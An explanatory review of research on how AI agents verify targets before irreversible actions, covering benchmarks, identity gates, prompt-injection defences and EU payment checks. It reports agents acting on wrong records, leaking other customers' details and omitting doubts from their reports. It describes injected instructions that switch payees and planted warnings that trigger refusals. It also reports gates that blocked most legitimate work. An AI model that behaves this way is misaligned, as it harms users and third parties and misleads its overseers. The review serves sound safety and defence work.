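Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, compensable ones and irreversible ones. They class email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any message intended for outsiders in R4.

The two pairs of definitions serve different purposes. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds while an agent is working, so they require only that the outcome be acceptable under the new instructions. A second email repairs the damage from an invitation that gave the wrong time for dinner, but not from an email that sent one patient's test results to another, because the harm is that the recipient now knows them. Before sending an email to the wrong address, an agent often can't tell whether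 a correction would repair the harm, so R4 is the safer class for a rule about identifying targets.

Copies and delayed deletion cannot undo a disclosure, because they restore the sender's records but don't make the reader forget. Deleting a public post has the same limit. Waghmare and Sufi make one debatable exception for actions that trigger a notification only as a side effect, which they classify by whether anyone can reverse the main change. A reviewer who counted every notification as a disclosure would put many more tools in R4, and some of the disagreement in Waghmare and Sufi's review came from assumptions about who might be watching.

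An operator can hold the message back. Mohammadi and colleagues' system makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but queues the email until the rest of the job has succeeded. In a test, it released all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that similarly holds back outside effects until it has checked the whole task.

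Holding an email only delays it, however. Atomix depends on correct labels, so it would send an email at once if someone had marked the email tool as reversible. Unless the operator adds a separate check of the content, Atomix will also release a confirmation addressed to the wrong customer as soon as the flight, hotel and car are booked.

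## Checking that the agent has the right target

A user asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The agent's search shows one reservation under that name but a total count of two. If the agent cancels the one it can see, it may cancel another Sophia Silva's flight. Zhao and colleagues use this example to work out what an agent must establish about a target before acting on it. Their answer is closer to positive identification than other research on agents, although they based it on linguistics and logic rather than military practice.

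### The look-or-ask standard

Most requests take something for granted, which linguists call a presupposition. A user who wants "the reservation for Sophia Silva" cancelled assumes that exactly one reservation fits. A listener normally goes along with a presupposition unless somebody objects. For an agent, a tool result can serve as the objection, such as when it lists two matching reservations and so shows that the user's assumption is false.

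Under the look-or-ask standard, an agent may act only if every claim behind the act reaches one of three states before the user loses the chance to object:

- settled, meaning that what the agent has observed shows the claim to be true, as when a search that lists every match returns one reservation;
- resolved, meaning that the agent put the question to the user, who answered it or explicitly authorised the act as it stood;
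- disclosed, meaning that the agent told the user about the doubt while someone could still undo the act.

An agent's evidence is the set of all situations that could have produced the results it has seen, and a claim is settled only if it is true in all of them. Some search tools return only the first match, whether one reservation fits or five. With such a tool, the claim that only one reservation fits stays unsettled even when it is true, so an agent that knows its search works this way has to ask every time.

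Look-or-ask has a precedent in American agency law, the law on people who act for others. An agent who should realise that an instruction can be read in conflicting ways ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

The standard is stricter than a threshold based on expected cost, because it requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a second match is. Suppose acting without asking hits the wrong record once in 200 requests, and a question costs 20 dollars in delay and annoyance. If a mistake costs 10,000 dollars, the expected loss is 50 dollars, so the agent should ask. If a mistake costs 100 dollars, the expected loss is 50 cents and asking isn't worthwhile, but the standard still requires it unless the agent can disclose the doubt in time. The advantage of the standard is that nobody has to know the error rate, which an operator could not learn from searches that hide the second match.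 A search that lists every match removes most of the conflict between the two approaches, since it usually settles whether the agent has the right record with little effort.

### What no agent can find out

An airline's records could contain one Sophia Silva or two, and everything the agent is allowed to read could look the same in both cases. Zhao and colleagues prove that any agent is then equally likely to act before asking its first question in both cases.

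The agent starts from the same instruction whether there are two records or only one, so it chooses its first search with the same probabilities. The search returns the same results with the same probabilities, so the agent's second move has the same probabilities too, and so on until it acts or asks. A more cautious model would ask more often, but the increase would be the same in both cases.

If the two versions look slightly different, the agent can do slightly better:

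|*α*₁ − *α*₂| ≤ *ε*

Here *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the probabilities that the agent acts before asking when there is one record and when there are two. The limit *ε* is the total variation distance between the two versions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of things the agent might see. If *ε* is 0.05, an agent that acts before asking in 95 per cent of one-record cases will also do so in at least 90 per cent of two-record cases.

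A second proposition is that added checks reduce acting equally in both versions if they are based only on the same results. This applies to a line in the prompt, a gate in front of the call or a second model reviewing the first one's work. An operator who wants fewer mistakes without more questions has to give the agent new information. *TWS-V* (2026) describes a similar limit for agents that operate software from screenshots. When the current image can't separate a valid action from an invalid one, no checker can reduce wrong actions without also reducing completions.

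Captain Rogers of the Vincennes was in a similar position, because his large displays could not have shown him that the airliner was climbing, however carefully he studied them.

Zhao and colleagues had an AI model read the source code of 418 lookup tools to find out how common such blind spots are. Among the tools from MCP servers and agent toolkits that limit how many results they return, about two in five (85 tools) gave no sign that more results existed. For 73 of those 85, the underlying service reported that there were more, but the tool dropped that information.

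The danger is smaller than this suggests, because nearly all of those tools return at least ten records, enough to show both Sophia Silvas. The survey found only four clear cases of a tool returning just the first of several possible matches, and three of them were in benchmarks. The researchers chose the servers and toolkits by hand, so we can't use these counts to estimate a rate for deployed tools in general.

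An agent can still miss a record in a long result list, even when it could ask for more results. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) examined session logs from software that passes tool results to coding agents, and found that the agents never requested a second batch. They would have missed any competing record that appeared only in that batch.

### Counting a record and showing it

Zhao and colleagues tested agents with 16 task templates they wrote, each asking for an irreversible action on a record that the user describes. They ran 36 earlier agents, built on models from many companies, 80 times in each condition, with a system prompt that stated only the agent's role. They also ran three of the newest models available in October: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. When two records matched the description, they matched it equally well, so an agent that picked one was guessing.

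| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with the limit mentioned in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
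| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents acted far more often after seeing a count of two than after seeing a list of two items, even though both show equally well that the user's assumption is wrong. They had generally noticed the count, since most could report it correctly when asked in a separate test. Several cited it in their reasoning and then acted anyway.

The difference seems to depend on whether the agent opened the second record, which was one search away. Earlier agents acted in 8 per cent of the runs where they opened it and 74 per cent of the runs where they did not. Caution could explain part of this gap, since a careful agent may be more likely both to open the record and to hold back. But when the researchers compared runs of the same agent on the same template, the agent still acted 48 percentage points less often when it opened the record.

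When the search counted the second record, the newest models always opened it and then never acted. More reasoning had a similar effect on one earlier model, gpt-oss-120b. As its reasoning effort increased from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8 to 95 per cent, and the share in which it acted fell from 95 to 3 per cent. It still acted almost every time there was only one match. Better models may therefore largely solve the problem when the search counts the second record, but they don't help when the search hides it. When there was no sign of a second reservation, the newest models acted about as often as when only one existed.

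Zhao and colleagues also tested a system prompt instruction for the agent to stay within what the user's words authorise, and to report back and ask if several records fitted the description, none did, or a record contradicted the user. With this instruction, acting under the count fell from 54 to 9 per cent across the earlier agents. The single failure at PocketOS could not show how effective written rules are, but these results suggest that a specific instruction can help a great deal.

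The instruction also stopped a lot of legitimate work. With it, 16 of the 36 agents acted in no more than a quarter of runs even when the search listed a single match. Only seven acted in at least 80 per cent of those runs but far less often when the search count showed a second record. When the search returned only the first match, every agent's rate of acting with two records stayed within 9 percentage points of its rate with one, as the proof predicts.

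The user's statements about the target also affect whether agents act. In another set of tasks, the user asked for a folder to be removed and added "It is empty", although the folder's record showed one item. Among 27 agents that reliably acted when the claim was true, adding the false claim reduced the share that acted from 67 to 28 per cent. The agents treated the claim as something to check against the record. But when the user said that there was only one reservation and the search counted two, the share that acted rose from 65 to 78 per cent among 18 reliable agents.

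The two sets of tasks differ in several ways, so the reason for the contrast is uncertain. Still, it suggests that users can easily help the agent by saying what they believe about the thing they want deleted. For example, "Delete this volume, nothing in production uses it" gives the agent a claim it can test.

The researchers told 13 agents that the action could be undone and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back then acted more often, but disclosure was poor. Of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs. Under a policy of "act, then notify" for restorable actions, the software should therefore send the notice, because the agent may leave out the one fact that would prompt the user to object.

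### Two customers with one name

The same problem appears in tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent handles orders for a simulated shop, and one of its tools returns the first customer who matches a given name and zip code. No two customers in the original data share both, so the benchmark could not reveal this problem. For each of 87 tasks, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the requester's name and zip code. They ran 13 earlier agents on these tasks, with another AI model playing the customer.

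They compared the original lookup with three alternatives. The first returned every match. The second also added each customer's street address, with part of the house number hidden. The third, the street check, returned no account until the agent supplied a street that matched exactly one of the candidates. In the runs reported below, the simulated customer knew their street and would give it if asked.

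| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, only one such customer | – | – | 66.0% |
| Original, other customer stored first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Original, requester stored first | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

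In about a quarter of conversations with the original lookup, the order in which the shop happened to store two customers determined whether the agent changed the wrong person's account. The newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol never acted on a counted record in the earlier experiment, but here they changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations combined, because nothing indicated that there was a second customer.

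Listing every match removed most of the errors but created a privacy problem, because agents read both customers' profiles to tell them apart and repeated details from the wrong one. When part of the house number was hidden, agents instead leaked details while asking the customer which address was theirs. They read out the candidate addresses and named the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of the relevant conversations.

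The street check avoids this because the server makes the comparison. The agent passes on what the customer said and gets back either one account or an error, so it has no second profile to confuse or leak. The zeros in the table follow from this design, so the experiment tested only whether the extra step would stop agents from finishing. The completion rate stayed within a point of the rate with one customer.

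That result assumes a truthful customer who knows the street. Nobody has tested the check with a customer who lies or has recently moved. Knowing the street also proves little about who is asking, since any neighbour knows it, so a real shop would need proper authentication as well. A father and son who share a name and a house would both get an error and need another way to be identified. The check also makes two changes at once, telling the agent which detail to ask for and withholding the candidate accounts until it has the answer. An agent that saw the full list but was told to ask for the street might avoid wrong accounts just as well, though it could still leak the other customer's data.

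Stricter instructions were a poor substitute. One variant added a warning to the lookup result that other customers might match, and a sentence to the policy that such a result did not identify the customer. The two newest models then avoided wrong changes only by making no changes. On ordinary tasks with one customer, the two additions together cut these models' completed conversations from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80. The shop could then identify these customers only by email address, which the simulated customers did not have.

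A question about the target helps only if the answer can be used to distinguish between the candidates. In other runs, the same two models made 14 changes to the wrong account after questioning whether it was the right one. None of these changes followed an answer that singled out an account, and ten followed replies that could not have singled one out.

A hosting company could apply the street check's design to deletions. The agent at PocketOS believed it was deleting a staging volume. If Railway's delete command had required the caller to name the environment as well as the volume, the agent would presumably have entered "staging". The server could then have compared that with its own record and refused the deletion. An agent might then retry with "production", so a mismatch should block further attempts until a person has looked at it.

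### Tying the action to the record

Finding the right record is not quite enough, because the agent can still act on a different one. A gate can require a verified link between the user's words and the record in the tool call. Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, describe one that works in five steps:

- For each tool, a list states which targets the agent must identify first. Sending an email requires a recipient, and cancelling a meeting requires a calendar event.
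- The gate collects every plausible candidate for each name or description in the request.
- It scores each candidate between 0 and 1 for how well it fits.
- It accepts the best candidate only if its score exceeds a minimum and also beats the second-best score by a set margin. Otherwise the agent must ask, using details that distinguish the candidates.
- It records the evidence for the choice.

Checking the margin between the top two scores catches ambiguous matches that a single confidence threshold would miss. If Alex Chen scores 0.93 and Alex Kumar scores 0.91, both pass a minimum of 0.9, but the scores give almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

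Babu and Indukuri tested this on 60 office tasks with five models. The agents always chose the right tool, but without the gate they applied it to the wrong person, document or event in 24 to 26 per cent of runs. When they had to choose between calendar events by date or version, they were wrong in at least 90 per cent of runs, and when a request involved a shared name, they were wrong in 20 per cent. They made no mistakes with near-duplicate records or different versions of a document.

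With the gate, wrong-target actions fell to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from about 74 per cent to 32 per cent, or to 26 per cent in a version that also required recorded evidence. The comparison overstates the gate's safety benefit, because the agents without it had to act and could not ask. It also doesn't show how many of the gate's stops were unnecessary. The simpler gate stopped 68 per cent of runs, although only about 8 per cent involved a request that nobody could have resolved without the user. In at least three in five of its stops, an agent without the gate would have acted correctly.

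Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the request had a single plausible target. The scores were also a weak point because structured prompts had the models compare candidates, so the thresholds depended on the models' own judgement.

A gate can require particular records before it allows an action, but those records must describe the exact object in the agent's call. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give the example of a customer whom a shop has charged twice. If an agent reads the first charge and then refunds the second, it has not established the amount or the refund conditions for the second, even if they are identical. Their benchmark keeps a ledger of the facts the agent has seen about each record, and it fails an agent that acts before the ledger is complete, even when the action is right.

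By this measure, agents often act too early. Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, each with two sets of supporting software. On tasks that needed a single action, agents acted before they had the required evidence in 37 to 67 per cent of the runs in which they acted. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations got the action right at least 93 per cent of the time. The required evidence covered amounts and permissions as well as identity, so the early-action figures overstate how often agents fail to check the target. Still, the results suggest that a gate holding each action until the ledger is complete would be useful, because agents rarely fail after that point.

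The results are also a reason not to rely on simply asking a model whether an action is safe. Three of the combinations judged proposed actions correctly at least 95 per cent of the time when they were given the facts. On the same cases, they succeeded at most 52 per cent of the time when they had to gather the facts and act.

When the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, three models still acted in roughly half of the cases. When the requester insisted that the missing record had been checked and was fine, they acted in only six to ten of 43 cases. The false claim about the empty folder had a similar effect, perhaps because stating a claim draws attention to the evidence for it.

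A server can also fix the target after one check, so that the agent never supplies it again. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated utility company where voice agents answer the billing line. A caller must give an account number, a full name and one further detail, such as the amount of the last bill. A failed attempt does not reveal which detail was wrong, and three failures lock the check. Once a caller passes, every later tool acts on the verified account and ignores any account number the model supplies, so the model can't switch to another customer's account during the call.

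Across almost 3,800 calls, agents respected this verification gate 99 per cent of the time but made the required account changes only 55 per cent of the time. The 99 per cent includes calls in which the agent never verified anybody and left the account alone. Verification establishes whose account the agent may change, but the agent can still enter the wrong payment or forget to enter one.

All such designs depend on the server knowing who is calling. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that many MCP servers never check the caller's identity, or grant permission once and then extend it to whoever calls next. Such a server could bind an action to a verified account that belongs to the previous caller.

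### Deceiving the check

In the cases so far, the records were incomplete or confusing, but nobody had tampered with them. An attacker can also change the target through indirect prompt injection, by hiding instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads and follows while doing a legitimate job. *DefenseComposer* (2026) lists a changed transfer recipient among the possible results. A check that the action is permitted and the target is real would pass, because the user did ask for a transfer and the new recipient's account exists.

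An ordinary log may not show afterwards that the target was switched. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that such a log may record that the agent read a web page and then sent an email, but not whether the address came from the page or from the user.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks where a target came from. A value such as a payee's account number must have integrity, meaning an attacker could not have forged its origin, and authorisation, meaning the user chose that origin. An account number in a digitally signed advertisement has integrity but lacks authorisation, because the user never asked the agent to take payment details from the advertisement.

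Three sources can satisfy both requirements: the user's request and account identity, an authenticated source that the user named, and protected records of the user's past actions. If the user says to follow Alice's email, the software accepts a value from a message that the mail system has authenticated as Alice's. A claim in the text that the message is from Alice isn't enough.

Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model uses the user's request to set the permitted source for each sensitive value. Later, ordinary code compares each proposed value with the text from those sources and blocks the call if it finds no match. This comparison doesn't use a language model, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the hidden instructions.

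On a benchmark called AgentDyn, attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, succeeded in about half of attempts without the protection and in 0.3 per cent with it. When nobody was attacking, the agent completed 47 per cent of tasks without the protection and 37 per cent with it. The guarantee holds only if the mail system authenticates senders correctly, the tools are trustworthy, and nobody can slip false values into the protected records. The software therefore also has to check what the agent itself writes to those records. If an agent could copy a payee from a malicious invoice into the user's address book, the software would treat that payee as verified the next time.

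ROPE would not have stopped the agent from cancelling Sophia Silva's flight. If both reservations appear in a protected record, both have an acceptable origin, and the software would let the agent cancel either one. The street check does pick out one customer from the shop's database, but it works only if nobody has corrupted the database. An agent that might confuse two targets and might also be attacked needs both kinds of check.

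Forged or outdated records are hard to catch by reading them. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested this with agents that change the settings of computer networks. After each change, a checker had to decide from a file of device readings whether the network now worked as intended. They prepared 27 files whose readings looked right but came from the wrong router, had been swapped for another record, or predated a fault. A checker that checked only the content accepted all 27, while one that also verified the source and time rejected them all. Both checkers accepted all nine clean files from a working network.

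Using a second AI model as a reviewer did not help when Zhang and colleagues tested it. They gave two models six clean files and 24 altered ones, with defects such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw output from a device, and both models accepted all 30. A short set of fixed rules caught every altered file, but the researchers had written those rules for exactly these four kinds of defect, so they would probably miss a fifth. The models were small, and larger ones might notice more. But a forgery can have no visible flaw, and then the earlier proof applies to the reviewer as well, because no reviewer can tell a false record from a true one by reading if the two read exactly alike. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) adds that agents tend to treat whatever their tools return as true.

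A second check is therefore most useful when anyone who could have corrupted the first could not also have corrupted the second. Suppose an email announces a supplier's new bank details and gives a phone number for confirming them. Calling that number adds nothing, because a fraudster would have supplied it along with the bank details. The agent could instead call the number in last year's contract or ask the bank for the name on the account. Checks also need separate sources to catch honest mistakes, like the one that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An agent that finds a volume labelled "test" in two inventories should check whether any live service is connected to it, since a production volume mislabelled as "test" would still have live connections.

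Attackers can also exploit an agent's caution. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes planted warnings that make an agent refuse legitimate work, and proposes that the agent verify a warning's source before stopping.

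## Identity checks before money moves

An agent that doubts a supplier's new bank details could ask the bank whose name is on the account. Banks in much of Europe now answer that question before a transfer, though until recently they did not have to. Under EU payment law, a transfer is correct if the money reaches the account number on the order, even if the account holder's name doesn't match the name on the order. A customer who copies the number from a forged invoice can therefore pay a stranger even though the order has the supplier's name on it.

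Payment providers also vary their checks with the risk. A customer may be able to spend 20 euros online without entering a code but need two kinds of proof of identity to spend 2,000. The limit for payments with less proof depends partly on how much fraud the provider has had.

### How a payee name check works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) has required payment providers in the euro area to offer a free name check since 9 October 2025. Providers in member states with other currencies have until 9 July 2027. In the usual case, the check works like this:

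1. The payer enters the payee's name and account number.
2. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank.
3. The payee's bank compares the name with the one it holds for that account.
4. The payer's bank shows the payer the result, with a warning if the names differ.
5. Only then can the payer authorise the transfer.

Britain's version, Confirmation of Payee, started in 2020 and is very similar. It uses the payee's name, account number and sort code, which identifies the bank and branch. Finastra's *Streamlining Financial Transactions* (2025) shows that the check also compares the account type. Both systems return one of four results.

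| Result | What it means | What the payer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name and account belong together | That they match |
| Close match | The names differ slightly, for example by an accent or a nickname | The name on the account |
| No match | The account is in a different name | That the money may go to someone else |
| Unavailable (UK) or other (EU) | The banks could not make the comparison, for example because the request timed out | That nobody has checked the name |

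After a close match or no match, British banks may tell the customer to contact the intended payee, according to UK Finance's *Changing the name of the game*.

A close match is convenient for people but risky with an agent, because once the bank has shown the name on the account, the agent can copy it into the order, run the check again and get a full match. The second result adds no evidence, since the agent has only repeated what the bank told it. Software that runs the check for an agent should therefore take the name from the user or the contract and not let the agent change it to match the bank's answer.

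Even a correct match shows only that a name and an account belong together. If two customers are called Sophia Silva, both accounts pass, and so does the account of a fraudster who asks for money in his own name. The check is much better at catching a forged invoice that keeps the supplier's name but changes the account number, unless the forger has opened an account in a similar name. For companies, some banks let the payer enter a tax number or another official identifier instead of a name, which removes most of the ambiguity.

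The EU check also has gaps. Siebrecht and a co-author note that it does not cover transfers to loan or fixed-term deposit accounts, or to banks that do not yet have to take part. Businesses can opt out when they submit many payments as a package. A company might well use an agent to submit such a package, and one bad supplier list could misdirect all the payments in it.

### Who bears the loss after a warning

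The payer can go ahead whatever the result, because the regulation forbids providers from letting the check block a payment. A bank that ran the check properly is not liable if the account number was wrong, so a payer who ignores a warning generally bears the loss. If the bank failed to run the check properly and the money went to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payer without delay. It can then recover its loss from the payee's bank if that bank caused the failure.

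Since 7 October 2024, payment firms in Britain have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Firms paid back £47 million under this policy by the end of that year, according to Pay.UK's *Protection and fraud prevention in payments*. A firm can refuse to reimburse a victim who ignored its warnings through gross negligence. The policy covers only fraud, so it does not help a customer who paid the wrong account by mistake.

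All these rules depend on the payer reading the warning. If an agent is operating the bank's website, the agent sees the warning, and the loss may fall on a person who never saw it. The European Union regulation partly addresses this. When a payment initiation provider, a licensed firm that places payment orders for customers, supplies the payee's details, it must ensure that they are correct and compensate the bank if it fails to do so. A company that offers a payment agent as a licensed service would presumably have this duty, but a user who runs a general-purpose agent in a browser would probably have nobody to claim from.

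The EU is about to extend the name check to all credit transfers. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still has to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, providers would have to refuse an order when the name and account did not match. But the compromise text published by the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the existing rule that the payer may proceed despite a mismatch. Since this text is what would become law, the check will probably remain a warning.

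### Misdirected payments and fraud

Pay.UK, which runs the British service, reports in *Confirmation of Payee* that the rate of claims banks send each other to recover mistaken payments fell by 53 per cent. This is the best figure on the check's effect, though other changes may have contributed to the fall. A large effect on honest mistakes is still plausible, because a wrong account number will usually belong to someone with a different name, and the payer has no reason to ignore the warning.

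The evidence on fraud is weaker. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator found in 2021 that the check had helped to prevent an even larger rise in scams, according to Vixio, a regulatory news service. This is hard to test while scams are rising, because it depends on how many there would have been without the check. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) does not test the claim, because it covers the reimbursement rules and the publication of firms' fraud data, not the name check. A criminal on the phone can also persuade a victim to ignore a warning, and hidden instructions in an invoice might cause an agent to do the same.

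### A code for one payment

Name checks help establish who the payee is, while strong customer authentication is meant to establish that the payer approved the payment. EU law generally requires this authentication when someone logs in to their payment account online or makes an electronic payment. The payer must supply at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint.

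The detailed rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) require this evidence to produce an authentication code that the provider accepts only once. A failed attempt must not reveal which element was wrong, and the provider must block access after at most five consecutive failures.

For a remote payment, the code must also be specific to that payment, a requirement called dynamic linking. Suppose an agent prepares a payment of 480 euros to a plumber. The bank's app shows the user the amount and the payee, the user approves with a fingerprint, and the bank generates a code for that amount and payee. If malicious software then changes the account number, or the agent changes the amount to 4,800 euros, the code becomes invalid. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the specified payees.

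Dynamic linking protects the user's choice of payee, but it can't show that the choice was right. If the agent took the plumber's account number from a forged invoice, the code will tie the payment to the forger's account. A bank therefore also needs the name check, which might catch the forger's account but can't prevent a later change of payee.

Authentication is also weaker evidence of consent when an agent is involved. An agent that knows the password and can operate the phone's banking app could supply both elements itself, and the code would then prove only that the agent had access. The rules require that a breach of one element must not compromise the others, and that providers reduce the risk when both are on one device, but the elements are no longer independent if an agent has full control of that device. Under the Council of the EU text, authentication alone is not necessarily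 enough to prove that the payer authorised a payment.

### Exemptions that depend on the fraud rate

Many customers would abandon online purchases if every one required two kinds of proof, so the rules allow exemptions. A provider may skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to 30 euros if the exempted payments since the last authentication total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. These limits stop someone from splitting a large payment into many small ones. Providers may also skip strong authentication for payees on the customer's trusted list, but the customer must authenticate to add a payee. If an agent tried to add a name from a malicious invoice to that list, the customer would have to authenticate first.

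The exemption for low-risk payments is the closest thing in payments to a confidence threshold for agents. A provider may use it for larger amounts if it has less fraud. The annex to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets these limits:

| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |
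| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |

The fraud rate is the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, over 90 days. Fraudulent payments count even if the provider later recovers the money. A provider with 50,000 euros of fraud in 100 million euros of remote card payments has a rate of 0.05 per cent. It may exempt card payments of up to 250 euros, but would have to cut fraud to 10,000 euros to reach the 500-euro limit. If it had the same rate on credit transfers, it could not use this exemption for them.

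Besides keeping its fraud rate low, the provider must score each payment in real time and may exempt it only if it finds no sign of trouble, such as unusual spending, malware or a payee in a high-risk location. If its fraud rate exceeds the limit, it must tell the regulator immediately, and after two consecutive quarters above the limit it loses the exemption for that range. It can use the exemption again after one quarter within the limit. Auditors review the method and the reported fraud rates at least once a year.

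A higher rate of fraud is acceptable on smaller payments because less money is lost each time, just as an agent can make fewer checks when its mistakes would do little harm. If fraud reached the highest rate the table allows at each limit, the average loss on a card payment would be 5 cents at 500 euros, 15 cents at 250 and 13 cents at 100. Providers also have a reason to be careful with exemptions, because under EU law a customer whose bank did not require strong authentication does not bear the loss from an unauthorised payment, unless the customer acted fraudulently.

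An amendment to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) has since changed the rules on access to account information, but the consolidated text of September 2023 still contains the exemption. The new Payment Services Regulation could change the figures in the table. It keeps dynamic linking but calls for the European Banking Authority (EBA) to draft new exemptions, including new conditions for low-risk payments.

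An organisation could adapt this scheme for its agents, letting them make payments without a check up to an amount that depends on their record, and withdrawing the permission after two bad quarters. It would need to count mistakes as well as fraud, because providers measure only fraud, and an agent that paid the wrong supplier by mistake would leave that rate unchanged. The EBA has also confirmed that the rate covers authenticated and exempted payments together, which can hide a high rate on the exempted ones. Suppose a provider exempts 10 million of its 100 million euros in card payments, and all of its 10,000 euros in fraud falls on those exempted payments. Its overall rate is 0.01 per cent, low enough for the 500-euro limit, but the rate on the exempted payments is ten times higher. The rules require providers to record fraud separately for each exemption. An organisation should likewise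 measure its agents' unchecked payments separately, and use that rate to decide what they may do unchecked.

### Signed mandates for agents

Existing authentication rules fit agents badly. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons point out the British rules were written for payments people start themselves, not for agents making several on their behalf. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, says the EU has no special rules for agents and expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing. Payment providers still have to work out how to verify an agent and whether they can ensure that its payments follow the payer's instructions (Freshfields, 2026).

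Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, tries to supply that evidence with mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital records, so that anyone can detect a later change. A Checkout Mandate describes the purchase and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Each can be open, setting out what the user would accept, or closed, fixing one particular purchase.

If the user is present, they see the closed checkout and approve it and its payment, which is close to what dynamic linking requires. If the user is absent, the process has more steps. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* describes how it works in version 0.2:

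1. The user signs an open mandate with constraints, such as running shoes in size 43 for no more than 120 euros. It contains the agent's public key, which others can use to check the agent's signature.
2. The agent finds a pair and signs a closed mandate for that purchase with its own key.
3. The agent presents both mandates to the parties that verify the purchase.
4. They check the closed mandate against every constraint in the open one.

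After the merchant's payment processor accepts or rejects the payment, it returns a signed receipt. If the agent bought boots for 300 euros, the records would show that it had exceeded its authority, and the check should have stopped the purchase.

The records prove much less about the payee. If the user's constraints did not name a shop, a fraudulent site offering the right shoes for 90 euros would satisfy them. Naming the shop helps, but someone still has to verify that the merchant account belongs to that shop. A signature also can't show why the agent chose a payee. An agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page will sign the purchase with its usual key, and the mandate will be valid if the purchase meets the constraints.

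In the absent mode, the user does not see the final payee and amount before the agent commits to them. This is hard to reconcile with dynamic linking, which requires the payer to know both, so in the EU such payments may need an exemption. The low-value exemption would let an agent make a few small purchases between authentications.

The card networks' schemes focus more on identifying the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, has agents sign their requests so that a merchant can tell an approved shopping agent from a malicious bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent its own token to use in place of the card number. These measures help a merchant or bank decide whether to trust the agent, but a registered agent can still choose the wrong merchant.

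There is little evidence yet of how well AP2's mandates work. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, in April 2026. Three months later the web-analysis company Lumar (2026) found early pilots but no verified use in production by a third party. AP2 does not move money itself, so whether anyone can reverse a mistaken purchase depends on how the user paid.

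### Transfers nobody can recall

Customers can often dispute a card payment, and banks can sometimes recall a wire transfer. An instant bank transfer arrives within seconds, which leaves almost no time to stop it, and a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer is normally final.

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of one cryptocurrency. According to the crypto news site ForkLog, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given it a wallet with $50,000 and told it to make a million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply. A user on X asked for 4 SOL, a few hundred dollars in another cryptocurrency, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him all its Lobstar tokens and later wrote that it had meant to send four dollars.

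Reports differ on the size and cause of the mistake. ForkLog values the tokens at about $250,000, while the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports a software error that sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, which would put the intended gift at roughly $250, not four dollars. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the mistake to a crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its balance, so it mistook its whole holding for a recent purchase.

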